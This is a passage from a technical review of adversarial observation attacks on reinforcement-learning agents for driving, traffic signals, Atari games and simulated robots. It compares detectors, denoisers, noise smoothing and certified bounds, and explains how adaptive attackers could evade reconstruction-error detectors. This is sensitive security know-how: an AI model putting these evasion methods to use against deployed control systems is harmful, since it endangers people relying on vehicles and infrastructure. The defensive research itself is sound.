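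The 2025 paper doesn't state its ε, so nobody can check whether a larger budget explains the difference. The two agents may also have had different reward settings, since the 2025 agent earned 30.63 without an attack, while the 2026 agent's best average in training was 19.1. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023), from another group, reports an intermediate result. In its tests, a DQN agent in a faster-running version of the Highway task earned 24.91 without an attack. Under PGD with a budget of 3/255 (about 0.012), a quarter of RoAd-RL's largest, it earned 15.71, or 63% of its clean return.

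This affects how significant the averaged filters' success is. On the RoAd-RL agent, even a perfect defence could have raised the score by only about three points out of a hundred, and any distortion from the filters could easily have lowered it by more. RoAd-RL doesn't show whether the averaged filters would have helped, because it includes added noise but neither the autoencoder nor PCA.

FGSM may also be a poor guide to what a stronger attack would do. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Mohan, Xie and colleagues attacked models that predict a car's path from 97 numbers. These models learned from recorded driving and didn't control the car. At ε = 0.05, FGSM increased the error in the predicted final position by 1.8 to 2.9 metres, while PGD often increased it by more than 5 metres and in one case by nearly 8.

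RoAd-RL found the opposite for its Highway DQN, which scored higher under PGD (0.989) than under FGSM. This may be partly because RoAd-RL's default steps were half as large, relative to the budget, as those in the path-prediction tests.

### Other combinations for driving and traffic signals

Some recent driving agents combine two kinds of robust training instead of several filters. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) trains the agent against a learned attacker that has a limited number of perturbations and so has to save them for safety-critical moments. The training also limits how far the agent's response to a false observation may differ from its response to the true one. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) likewise trains an agent against an adversary that learns to find its critical weaknesses. This kind of defence puts nothing in front of the policy, so an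 attack on the policy is an attack on the whole defence. Adding filters creates a gap between a static attacker, which targets only the policy, and an adaptive one, which also accounts for the filters.

Traffic-signal controllers are an earlier example of defences working in parallel. Their agents observe the vehicles at a junction and decide which lanes get a green light. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2021), Haydari, Zhang and Chuah combined several detectors and found that the combination did best under both attacks they tried, FGSM and JSMA. Their project report, *Improving Security and User Privacy in Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers (TSC)* (2022), lists the parts as two sequential detectors and an autoencoder.

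A sequential detector adds up evidence over time, so a run of slightly odd observations triggers an alarm but a single one doesn't. This reduces false alarms, but the method is better suited to detecting continuous attacks, the kind Haydari and colleagues expected. Suppose each attacked observation adds 2 to a running total, each clean one subtracts 1 down to a minimum of zero, and the alarm sounds at 10. A continuous attack triggers it after five steps, but an attacker who alters every third observation never gets the total above 2. Haydari and colleagues describe no attack that tried to evade their detectors.

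More recent work on traffic signals focuses on repairing the observation. *RobustLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to restore attacked or missing sensor data without changing the controller. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a faster version that transfers between cities. Under attack, average travel times were 6.77% shorter with MDRC than with RobustLight.

The benefit depended heavily on the controller. On one simulated network in Hangzhou, the attack that changes the controller's decisions most gave these average travel times, in seconds:

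| Controller | No defence | RobustLight | MDRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced-CoLight | 754.66 | 323.48 | 352.27 |
| Advanced-MpLight | 313.53 | 318.14 | 331.27 |

Signals on a fixed timetable, which don't use sensor data and so aren't affected by false readings, took 495.57 seconds. Advanced-CoLight did much worse than the timetable until a corrector repaired its observations. Advanced-MpLight performed better without either corrector.

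Li, Liu and colleagues call two of their attacks adaptive because the attacker can query the controller to look for the observation that misleads it most. But the formulas for those attacks include the controller and not the diffusion model that repairs its input, so these attackers are static too, by the definition used for the averaged filters.

These tests also cover only the repair half of a combined defence. MDRC is designed to be switched on by a separate detector, but Li, Liu and colleagues applied it directly to the attacked observations, as if the detector had caught every attack. They leave testing detection and repair together to future work.

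## Detecting an attack, then correcting the observation

If the detector is reliable, running a corrector only after an alarm leaves most clean observations unaltered. Lin and colleagues built a simple version for Atari games in 2017, and Xiong and colleagues built a more elaborate one for simulated robots in 2022. The 2022 tests included attackers who knew about both parts of the defence, but the results suggest those attacks were weak.

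### Predicting the next frame

Visual Foresight, the frame-predicting detector by Lin and colleagues, raises an alarm if

Σₐ | π(a | x̂) − π(a | x) | > H

where x̂ is the predicted frame, x is the received frame and H is a threshold. After an alarm, the agent acts on x̂. A single network therefore supplies both the evidence of an attack and the replacement frame, so a poor prediction harms detection and correction together.

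Lin and colleagues trained a predictor for each of five games (Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man) on a million frames of play. They attacked a random half of the frames with FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, all with ε = 0.003. Visual Foresight generally detected these attacks better than three detectors designed for single images. One of the three was an autoencoder with nearly the same architecture as the predictor, but without the agent's actions as input.

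Lin and colleagues then varied the share of attacked frames from none to all. They plot the returns without giving numbers, but report that the agent kept performing well even when a large share of the frames was attacked. In Pong, they also compared predictors from six stages of training, and the more accurate ones detected attacks better. They therefore expect the method to suit games and robots in controlled indoor settings, where the next frame is fairly predictable.

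Tekgul and colleagues later rebuilt Visual Foresight, and some of the fixed patterns that they added to every frame defeated it in Freeway as well as in Pong. In Freeway, the agent scored 34 with no attack or defence and 32 with the defence alone, and these were its scores under attack with the defence:

| Attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, recomputed for each observation | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
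| Pattern from averaged gradients, computed early in the episode | 24.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Pattern from averaged gradients, computed in advance | 20.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Smallest pattern that changes most actions, varying over four frames | 22.9 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| Smallest pattern that changes most actions, the same on every frame | 25.8 | 25.6 | 23.9 |

These results weaken one of the arguments for Visual Foresight. Lin and colleagues thought that stored frames would hinder an adaptive attacker, who can't change them afterwards. An attacker using a fixed pattern doesn't need to, because the pattern is already in each frame when the agent stores it. Lin and colleagues also expected that an attacker who started early would be easier to spot, but two of the patterns reduced the score to almost nothing while running through nearly the whole episode. The attackers hadn't designed any of these patterns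 to fool the frame predictor, so an adaptive attacker could probably do at least as well.

### A separate detector and denoiser

Xiong and colleagues used two recurrent variational autoencoders, one to detect attacks and the other to repair observations. A recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier observations from step to step. A variational autoencoder compresses each observation into a probability distribution, draws a random sample z from that distribution, and rebuilds the observation from z, so the output varies slightly even when the input is the same.

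The detector uses its memory of earlier observations to reproduce the latest one, s̃. If any number in the reproduction is off by more than a threshold C (‖s̃ − det(s̃)‖∞ > C), the detector raises an alarm and the denoiser's estimate replaces s̃. Like MagNet's detectors, this one learns only from clean data, so it should reproduce altered observations badly.

The denoiser needs pairs of attacked and clean observations. Collecting them by attacking a working robot would be dangerous because it would fall over repeatedly, so Xiong and colleagues recorded clean episodes and attacked the recordings afterwards. The denoiser learned to turn each altered observation back into the recorded original. This method still takes a lot of data. For Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, they recorded 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, which is about 12 days of walking at the simulator's usual 20 steps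 a second.

The defence never changes the policy, so the agent behaves exactly as before when the detector finds no attack. The defence can also protect a policy that someone else has trained, and half of the agents in the experiments came from a public collection. Xiong and colleagues also describe an optional penalty, borrowed from robust training, on how much an attack can change the agent's action. They apply it to the denoiser's weights, not the policy's.

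They prove that the value an agent loses to an attack is at most a constant times the denoiser's largest error:

largest loss of value ≤ β · max ‖den(s̃) − s‖₂

The bound shows why an accurate denoiser should help, but it guarantees little in practice. Its constant β includes the very large constant from the theorem behind robust training and a limit on how sharply the policy responds to its input. The bound also assumes that every attacked observation goes through the denoiser, but those the detector misses do not.

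### Static attacks on five robots

Xiong and colleagues tested the defence on five simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robots' observations range from 11 numbers for Hopper, which has one leg, to 376 for Humanoid. Each robot had two agents, one using PPO and the other using TD3, an algorithm that learns a value function Q and a policy with no randomness.

There were four attacks. The "opposite" attack changes the agent's action as much as possible, and the Q-function attack steers the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value. The "optimal" attack is the learned attacker that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. The "enchanting" attack plans a sequence of harmful actions, looks for a perturbation that makes the policy take the first one, and replans at the next step. The denoiser was trained only on the opposite and Q-function attacks, because the other two require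 interaction with a live robot.

The budget was 0.075 for Hopper, 0.1 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the others. In the table, each entry under an attack gives the return without the defence, then with it. The clean entry gives the return with the defence on, then that return as a share of the original agent's.

| Agent | Clean return | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | Enchanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
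| Hopper, TD3 | 3,506 (97%) | 390 / 2,219 | 960 / 3,328 | 267 / 2,814 | 1,629 / 3,287 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,201 (100%) | 271 / 2,615 | 700 / 3,569 | 247 / 3,068 | 217 / 2,751 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,712 (100%) | 751 / 4,005 | 478 / 4,329 | 187 / 4,772 | 762 / 4,538 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,980 (99%) | 241 / 1,785 | 3,510 / 4,737 | −38 / 1,393 | 1,582 / 1,741 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8,935 (91%) | 1,770 / 8,946 | 1,603 / 8,471 | 1,017 / 8,174 | 1,802 / 8,838 |
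| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,634 (95%) | 1,072 / 6,115 | 1,665 / 4,218 | 833 / 3,765 | 274 / 4,477 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,804 (100%) | 603 / 3,516 | −46 / 2,137 | −893 / 2,809 | 522 / 4,729 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,538 (97%) | −351 / 5,404 | −157 / 1,042 | 558 / 4,574 | 196 / 5,497 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,438 (98%) | 431 / 4,849 | 454 / 4,042 | 585 / 5,130 | 420 / 5,125 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,429 (97%) | 531 / 3,161 | 406 / 3,508 | 415 / 3,630 | 396 / 1,695 |

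The defence raised the return in all 40 cases. Under attack, the defended TD3 agents averaged about 84% of their clean return and the PPO agents about 71%. The weakest result was for the PPO Ant agent under the Q-function attack, which kept only 19% of its clean return even though the denoiser had been trained on that kind of attack.

The clean returns held up because false alarms were fairly rare and did little harm. The detectors flagged at most 5% of clean observations, and the denoiser had also trained on clean observations, so its estimate after a false alarm was usually close to the truth. The detector that did so much harm in the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues substituted old observations rather than denoised ones.

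Under the Q-function attack, the defended PPO Walker2d earned 4,737, 19% more than it earned with no attack, and the PPO Hopper earned 11% more. Attacks rarely help a well-trained agent, so these differences are probably due to chance variation between runs. The paper gives no standard deviations, but differences of 10% or 20% between its figures may mean little.

### Comparison with an adversarially trained agent

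Xiong and colleagues compared their defence with ATLA, Zhang and colleagues' method, which alternates between training the agent and training an attacker against it. ATLA changes the policy itself and has no detector or corrector. The table gives each agent's average and worst return over the four attacks.

| Robot | ATLA average | ATLA worst | Defended PPO average | Defended PPO worst | Defended TD3 average | Defended TD3 worst |
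|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,192 | 1,761 | 3,001 | 2,615 | 2,912 | 2,219 |
| Walker2d | 1,988 | 1,430 | 2,414 | 1,393 | 4,411 | 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,104 | 4,617 | 4,644 | 3,765 | 8,607 | 8,174 |
| Ant | 4,310 | 3,765 | 4,129 | 1,042 | 3,298 | 2,137 |
| Humanoid | 3,311 | 2,719 | 2,999 | 1,695 | 4,786 | 4,042 |

In the ten comparisons Xiong and colleagues count, their defence wins six on average return and five on worst return. However, ATLA also trains its agents with PPO, so the defended PPO agents are the fairer match. They win on average return in only two of five tasks, and on worst return only in Hopper. On Ant, ATLA's worst return was 3,765, while the defended PPO agent's was 1,042. Much of the TD3 agents' advantage may come from starting with better policies. Without an attack, the defended TD3 agent earned 8,935 on HalfCheetah, while ATLA's agent earned 6,294.

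The test of ATLA was also harder, because the attacks targeted its policy, which is its whole defence. The static attacks on the newer defence did not take its detector and denoiser into account.

The case for the newer method is stronger on clean return and safety in training. The defended PPO agents' clean returns were 4% to 21% higher than ATLA's on four of the five robots and less than 1% lower on Hopper. ATLA also has to train under live attack, which is risky for a physical robot.

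### When the attacker knows about both parts

In the adaptive tests by Xiong and colleagues, the opposite, Q-function and enchanting attacks targeted the denoiser and policy together, π(den(s̃)), and included a term meant to prevent detection. The optimal attack trained a new attacker against the defended agent. The table shows each change in return from the static attack to the adaptive attack on the same defended agent. A negative number means knowing the defence helped the attacker.

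| Agent | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | Enchanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | +63% | +6% | +17% | +4% |
| Hopper, PPO | −16% | −18% | −12% | −11% |
| Walker2d, TD3 | +19% | +10% | 0% | +5% |
| Walker2d, PPO | +12% | −18% | −16% | +17% |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | −14% | +6% | +8% | +3% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | −23% | +10% | +17% | +20% |
| Ant, TD3 | −28% | −17% | −14% | −18% |
| Ant, PPO | −24% | +40% | +11% | −22% |
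| Humanoid, TD3 | +9% | +28% | −3% | −6% |
| Humanoid, PPO | +28% | +23% | +1% | +6% |

The largest fall in return was 28%, from 3,516 to about 2,530, for the TD3 Ant under the opposite attack. The same agent's lowest return was about 1,770, under the Q-function attack. But the return rose in 23 of the 40 cases, fell in 16 and stayed level in one. On average it rose by about 3%, so the attacker did slightly worse after learning about the defence.

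The adaptive attacks did no measurable damage to some agents. The TD3 Hopper's 63% rise brought its return to about 3,620, compared with 3,506 without an attack. The TD3 Walker2d also earned slightly more under each of the four adaptive attacks than without one.

Xiong and colleagues give two reasons for the rises. The detector and denoiser both contain randomness, which makes them harder to attack, and the attacker has to fool the policy and the detector at the same time. These reasons could explain why knowing the defence gains the attacker little, but not why it should make the attacker worse off. An adaptive attacker can always send the perturbation that the static attacker would have sent, so a good enough adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as the static one, apart from chance variation. The rises suggest that these attacks often missed perturbations already known to work.

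*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on attacks against image classifiers, suggests running many attacks and counting only the best one for each image. The same idea works for agents. If we take the lower of the static and adaptive returns in each of the 40 cases, the average change is a fall of 6.5%. This summarises the experiment better than the average rise of 3%, though choosing the lower of two noisy figures exaggerates the fall a little. Using the lower returns doesn't change the winner of any worst-case comparison with ATLA.

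### Why the adaptive attack may have been weak

Randomness can mislead an attacker who uses gradients. Each time the denoiser runs, it draws a new sample z, and the best perturbation for one draw may not work for the next. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many draws before taking a step:

g = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇J(s̃, zᵢ)

J is the attacker's objective and n is the number of draws. The random error in g shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so averaging 25 draws cuts it to a fifth. If an attack remains weak when n is large, randomness is probably not the reason. Xiong and colleagues don't report any averaging.

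Randomness is probably only part of the explanation. The optimal attack doesn't use the defence's gradients and is trained over many random draws, yet it also did less damage in five of ten cases after training against the defence. Reinforcement learning can produce attackers of very different strength from run to run, so several training runs for each agent would have helped.

The objective of the other three attacks has a more basic problem. An observation that escapes detection goes straight to the policy and never reaches the denoiser. This leaves an attacker with two distinct options:

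- keep the reconstruction error below C, and choose s̃ to do the most harm through π(s̃)
- accept the alarm, and choose s̃ to do the most harm through π(den(s̃))

The attack that Xiong and colleagues describe is designed to avoid the alarm, but it calculates the harm as if the denoiser would run. Suppose the car's detector allows position errors of up to a metre. An attacker might choose a 90-centimetre shift because the denoiser would turn it into a dangerous reading. But the detector allows that shift, so the denoiser never runs, and the raw reading may be harmless. A stronger test would run separate attacks for the cases with and without the denoiser, then keep whichever did more damage.

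The paper's appendix adds to the doubt. Its main text says that the attacker should lower the detector's reconstruction error, but the appendix says to maximise the detector term, and all three formulas there do so. That term is the distance between the detector's output and the true observation, ‖det(s̃) − s‖∞. Since s̃ is within ε of s, the error that the detector checks is at least this distance minus ε:

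‖s̃ − det(s̃)‖∞ ≥ ‖det(s̃) − s‖∞ − ε

Making the distance large enough is therefore certain to trigger the detector. This may only be a mistake in the write-up. If the experiments followed the appendix, they tested the denoiser reasonably well but hardly tested whether an attacker could evade the detector.

The formulas also give the detector term a fixed weight of 1. The Q-function attack therefore adds a reconstruction error, probably below 1, to a value that can reach the hundreds, so the detector term may have had almost no effect on the attack. The choice of weight can determine the result, as it did with the TriScore image detector.

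The timing of the attacks may also have favoured the defence. To limit the number of perturbations, the attacker attacks only when the value function predicts a future reward below a threshold, for example when a robot is about to fall. Xiong and colleagues set this threshold so that the attacks would severely damage undefended agents. A defended robot should come close to falling less often, so the same threshold would give the attacker fewer opportunities.

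Researchers working on image classifiers have developed checks for problems like these. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a defence can make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the harmful perturbations. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes searches that get stuck where the objective is flat, and uses attacks with no limit on ε to expose them. An attacker who can replace the whole observation should nearly always be able to make a robot fall, so if an unlimited attack fails, the search is probably at fault. Xiong and colleagues tested only one budget for each robot.

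Because of these weaknesses, the 28% fall is the most damage these particular attackers added, but it is little guide to the most that any attacker could add. The weaknesses don't show that the defence would fail against a better attack, but Tramèr and colleagues succeeded against classifier defences that had been tested similarly, which is a reason for caution.

### What each part contributes

Xiong and colleagues scored the detector and the denoiser separately but didn't report returns with either part removed. In most of the static tests, the detector missed fewer than 4% of attacked observations. With the PPO Hopper under the opposite attack, it missed almost none, but about three in ten of its alarms were false, judging by its reported accuracy scores.

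The denoiser's average error under the opposite attack was between 0.022 and 0.057, depending on the agent. If the attacker had changed every number by the full budget, the denoiser would have left 15% to 41% of the change in place. A low average error didn't guarantee a good return. The two Ant agents had errors of 0.022 and 0.023, but the TD3 agent kept 61% of its clean return and the PPO agent kept 98%. Ant's observation has 111 numbers, so the average error can be low even when errors are large in the few numbers that matter most to a policy.

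Since the detector caught nearly every static attack, the denoiser would probably have protected the agents about as well if it had always been on. The detector should help mainly on clean observations, where it keeps the denoiser from interfering. Determining how much it helps there would require measuring clean returns with the denoiser always on.

That missing experiment matters even more for adaptive attacks, because an attacker who evades the detector also avoids the denoiser, which would not be possible if the denoiser were always on. Removing the detector could therefore make the whole defence stronger if the denoiser does little harm to clean observations, though the detector may be worth the risk if that harm is large.

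It would also help to test the detector with a simpler replacement, such as a prediction from earlier observations alone. Unlike the denoiser, this prediction wouldn't use the latest altered observation, although earlier altered observations could still make it less accurate.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No published work appears to have retested this defence with stronger adaptive attacks. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, list it among earlier defences but don't test it. Their results are still relevant to detecting attacks by reconstruction error, because their attack used a diffusion model to generate false but realistic game frames and adjusted each frame to lower its reconstruction error in an autoencoder trained on clean frames.

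In Freeway, the two versions of this attack had average reconstruction errors of 1.02 and 1.05. An ordinary PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 had an error of 3.45. Catching the new attack would therefore require a much lower threshold than catching PGD. Two other detectors, which look for unusual changes between consecutive frames, also failed to flag either version.

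These results don't transfer directly to the robots. The attack had no fixed limit on how far it could change a frame, and its designers measured realism with the same autoencoder they had optimised the attack against. The detector by Xiong and colleagues also uses a memory of earlier observations. However, one version of the new attack builds each false frame to follow from the previous false ones, and a detector with such a memory would check for that kind of consistency.

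Newer attacks have also weakened correctors that run without a detector. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a median filter and a diffusion-based corrector on four Pong agents, and both struggled against several recent attacks, including the paper's own. Robust training has also advanced, so ATLA is no longer the obvious baseline. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), for example, proposes a "virtual" form of ATLA's alternating training.

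## Noise smoothing with a denoiser and robust training

An attack that evades Xiong and colleagues' detector also avoids their denoiser, but smoothing is always on. The agent adds random noise to every observation and acts on the majority or median answer. This constant noise lowers performance, but it makes it possible to prove limits on what any attacker can do, even one who knows the whole defence.

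In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) combined smoothing with a denoiser and with several kinds of robust training. They also built an attack that accounted for the noise and did far more damage than the usual one.

### Smoothing a finished agent

Sun and colleagues first added noise to already trained agents. They used three Atari games (Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner) and scaled the scores so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 is the ordinary DQN agent's clean score. Smoothing cut that agent's average clean score from 1.00 to 0.42, and a PGD attack with ε = 0.01 still reduced its average score to zero.

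Smoothing also harmed robustly trained agents. RADIAL is a form of robust training that uses computed bounds on how far a small perturbation can change the network's outputs. Smoothing a RADIAL agent cut its clean score from 0.93 to 0.31, and in Pong the agent went from winning every point to losing every point.

In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, four smoothed agents all scored exactly 22.2 without an attack, and two of them also scored 22.2 under PGD at every budget. These agents had probably stopped responding to the screen and just kept walking forward, which would make them hard to attack but not very good at the game.

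PPO agents tolerated noise better. On two simulated robots, smoothing lowered the ordinary PPO agent's clean score from 0.87 to 0.78 but barely raised its score under the worst attack, from 0.132 to 0.138.

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, found a similar loss with robots crossing a shared grid. Smoothing the trained policies cut clean success to about 65%, while the best of them reached 95% or more without smoothing.

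However, these comparisons leave out a stronger baseline. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) added noise during training as well as at test time, but Sun and colleagues describe it as smoothing only at test time and tested it that way.

### Cleaning each copy before the vote

S-DQN, Sun and colleagues' design for agents with a fixed list of actions, works in four steps:

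1. Make several copies of the observation and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Pass each copy through a denoiser D.
3. Let the Q-network choose an action for each cleaned copy.
4. Take the action that the most copies led to.

The Q-network comes from an agent that has already finished training, and it doesn't change. Only the denoiser learns, by minimising a weighted sum of two losses:

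L = λ₁ · L_R + λ₂ · L_TD

L_R = ‖D(s + noise) − s‖² ÷ N

L_TD = h( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(D(s + noise), a) )

N is the number of values in the observation, r is the reward, s′ is the next observation, and h is the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. L_R measures how well the denoiser restores the picture. L_TD measures how well the Q-value of the restored picture matches the reward plus the value of the next observation. L_TD matters because some pixels are more important than others. A denoiser that erased the ball in Pong would hardly raise L_R, since the ball covers only a few pixels, but it would make the Q-values badly wrong.

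Unlike Xiong and colleagues' denoiser, this one needs no examples of attacks, because it learns to remove random noise.

The denoiser is essential to S-DQN. When Sun and colleagues removed it, clean return dropped from 20.4 to −21 in Pong, from 34.0 to 0 in Freeway and from 47,480 to 960 in RoadRunner. Smoothing in general may not require a denoiser, because Kumar and colleagues trained DQN agents with noise and no denoiser on shortened versions of Pong and Freeway.

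Continuous actions, such as steering angles, rarely match exactly, so voting doesn't work and S-PPO takes the median instead. If five noisy copies lead to steering angles of −2, 1, 2, 3 and 40 degrees, the mean is 8.8 but the median is 2. S-PPO has no denoiser. It collects experience and updates its policy with smoothing on, so the policy learns to cope with the noise.

The choice of σ is a compromise between clean performance and robustness. In Freeway, S-DQN with σ = 0.05 scored 33.6 without an attack but 0 under an attack with ε = 0.05. Raising σ to 0.15 lowered the clean score to 26.4 and raised the score under attack to 20.2.

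### A guarantee for one action

Suppose that, over all possible noise, a share p₁ of copies leads to the most popular action and p₂ to the runner-up. An attacker can't change the agent's action with a perturbation whose ℓ2 length (its straight-line length) is below the certified radius R:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.1 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.05 × 2.56, or about 0.128.

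The proof relies on the fact that, under Gaussian noise, an attacker who shifts the observation by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹ of any action's share by at most d/σ. At worst, this value falls by d/σ for the leading action and rises by d/σ for the runner-up, so the two values can't be equal until d reaches R.

This argument works for any function that turns a noisy copy into a vote. The denoiser and the Q-network are both part of that function, so the limit holds even against an attacker with exact copies of them. The guarantee does not cover anything that runs before the noise is added. If a filter in front of the smoothing increased a change from 0.1 to 0.5, the radius would have to exceed 0.5 to protect the agent.

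Counting votes also avoids a problem with CROP, an earlier method that averaged Q-values. CROP's radius depends on the largest and smallest Q-values the network can produce. CROP estimated these from sample episodes, and if the estimate misses the extremes, the radius overstates the protection. In Sun and colleagues' example, the best action has a Q-value of 3 and the runner-up −3. The radius is 0.086 if Q-values range from −3.5 to 3.5, but only 0.007 if they range from −10 to 10.

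In practice, the agent estimates the vote shares from a limited number of copies. With 100 copies, Sun and colleagues subtract 0.122 from the leader's share and add 0.122 to the runner-up's to allow for sampling error. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a radius of 0.076, and even a unanimous vote gives only 0.116. The best S-DQN agent came close to that maximum, with radii of 0.104 in Pong and 0.113 in Freeway.

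Using 100 noisy copies took 0.115 seconds per step in Pong, which is too slow for 15 decisions a second. With five copies, each step took 0.009 seconds and the agent played almost as well. But the allowance for sampling error then grows to 0.55, so even a unanimous vote provides no guarantee.

The radius is also small per pixel, because it limits the combined change across all pixels. On a screen of 84 by 84 pixels, a radius of 0.128 lets every pixel change by about 0.0015 if the change is spread evenly, which is less than half a step on a 256-level brightness scale. The strongest attacks in these experiments could change every pixel by 0.05, about 33 times as much.

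The guarantee is only that the action stays the same, whether it is good or bad, so an agent with a large radius can still play badly. In Pong, one robustly trained agent with plain smoothing had a radius of 0.0615 and lost every point, while basic S-DQN had almost the same radius, 0.0619, and scored 20.4.

For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues prove a range instead. Under an attack of ℓ2 length ε, each part of the median action stays between these two percentiles of the actions that noise alone would produce:

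Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into the share of values below it. With σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the range runs from the 31st to the 69th percentile. The attacks on Hopper could change each of the 11 numbers in a Hopper observation by 0.075, a combined length of up to 0.25, which widens the range to the 11th through 89th percentiles. Whether that range is safe depends on how much the actions vary.

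### Guarantees for a whole episode

If the vote is close at even one step, an attacker may be able to change that action and therefore everything that follows. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the return directly. In their method, policy smoothing, the agent adds noise to each observation once and acts on the result, without a vote. The attacker has a single budget B for the whole episode:

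√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … ) ≤ B

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the perturbations at the first two steps. If the agent reaches a given return with probability p when there is noise but no attack, it reaches that return under attack with a probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

This is hard to prove because an attacker can watch how the agent responds to earlier noise and adjust. Kumar and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, adapting in this way is no better for the attacker than using the whole budget to change one number in the first observation. The bound therefore covers an attacker who saves the budget for a critical moment, like the narrow bridge in Schott and colleagues' example.

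The guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer. Suppose an agent wins 95% of the time with σ = 0.1, and an attacker can change each observation by 0.005. B grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is 0.05 over 100 steps and 0.25 over 2,500. The guaranteed chance of winning is 87% in the shorter game but only 20% in the longer one.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They obtained useful guarantees for a version of Pong that ends after one point (typically about 100 steps), but not for the full game. In the short version, and in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the guaranteed return was higher than an undefended agent's return under an actual attack. Their attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the bound allowed. They couldn't tell whether the bound was too pessimistic or the attack too weak.

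Sun and colleagues also give bounds on return for episodes of 2,500 steps. With a budget of 0.005 per step, enough to change one pixel by about one brightness level, basic S-DQN's bound was 14 in Pong and 28 in Freeway. These bounds apply to an agent that acts on a single noisy copy, not to one that takes a vote.

Their RoadRunner bound of 18,001 is unreliable. With σ at 0.05, B/σ is 5, so bounding the median return would require knowing roughly the worst result in 3.5 million episodes. They sampled 1,000, so the figure is probably close to the lowest return in the sample.

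Training can raise these bounds. CAMP, the noise-based defence that Peng and colleagues tested against bystander agents, trains a DQN agent to have a higher guaranteed return. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) do this by widening the gap between the two highest Q-values under noise. Adding this goal to standard training made the network overestimate its Q-values, so they had it imitate a second network trained in the standard way. They report guaranteed returns up to twice those of earlier methods.

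A more cautious agent can also have a better guarantee. In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained agents to maximise

(1/β) · log E[ exp(β · return) ] ≈ average return + (β/2) · variance of the return

with a negative β, which penalises variable results. In LunarLander, the guaranteed return improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then worsened at −0.8.

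They explain the pattern with an agent that decides when to repair a machine. A cautious agent repairs the machine early, so a false reading is less likely to change its decision, but an overcautious one pays for too many repairs. Their derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that the worst case has this form for the ℓ2 norm, so the assumption is less restrictive than it seems.

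### An attacker who accounts for the noise

The attacks in Sun and colleagues' experiments were far larger than the certified radius, so the results depend on how good the attacks were. Ordinary PGD optimises its perturbation on an observation without noise, but S-DQN's denoiser only receives noisy observations. Their "smoothed attack" adds fresh noise before each gradient step and computes the gradient through both the denoiser and the Q-network. They made the same change to PA-AD, an attack in which a learned director chooses how to push the agent's action.

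These are basic S-DQN's returns at ε = 0.05:

| Attack | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 34.0 | 47,480 |
| PGD | 19.4 | 32.0 | 17,740 |
| PGD, accounting for noise | 18.4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| PA-AD | 19.4 | 19.8 | 0 |
| PA-AD, accounting for noise | 18.6 | 13.0 | 0 |

Ordinary PGD lowered the return by 23.6% on average, and the version that accounts for the noise lowered it by 61.8%. The corresponding versions of PA-AD lowered it by 48.1% and 55.4%. If S-DQN had been tested only with ordinary PGD, it would have looked almost immune in Freeway, but under the PGD that accounts for the noise, it scored well below the 22 that an agent can probably get by always walking forward.

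A stronger attacker could probably do more damage, because the smoothed version of PGD uses one noise sample per gradient step instead of an average over many, and it doesn't target the most harmful action.

For S-PPO, accounting for the noise made little difference. On the two-legged robot Walker, for example, the learned attacker reduced the return to 944 in its ordinary form and 949 in its smoothed form. This may be because the attacker trains against the smoothed agent and so adapts to the noise anyway.

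The choice of attack mattered far more. On Humanoid, basic S-PPO earned a reward of 6,956 without an attack. It earned 6,336 under the attack that changes the action most, 4,620 under robust Sarsa and 6,785 under the learned attacker. PA-AD reduced its reward to 265, not much better than the undefended agent's 153.

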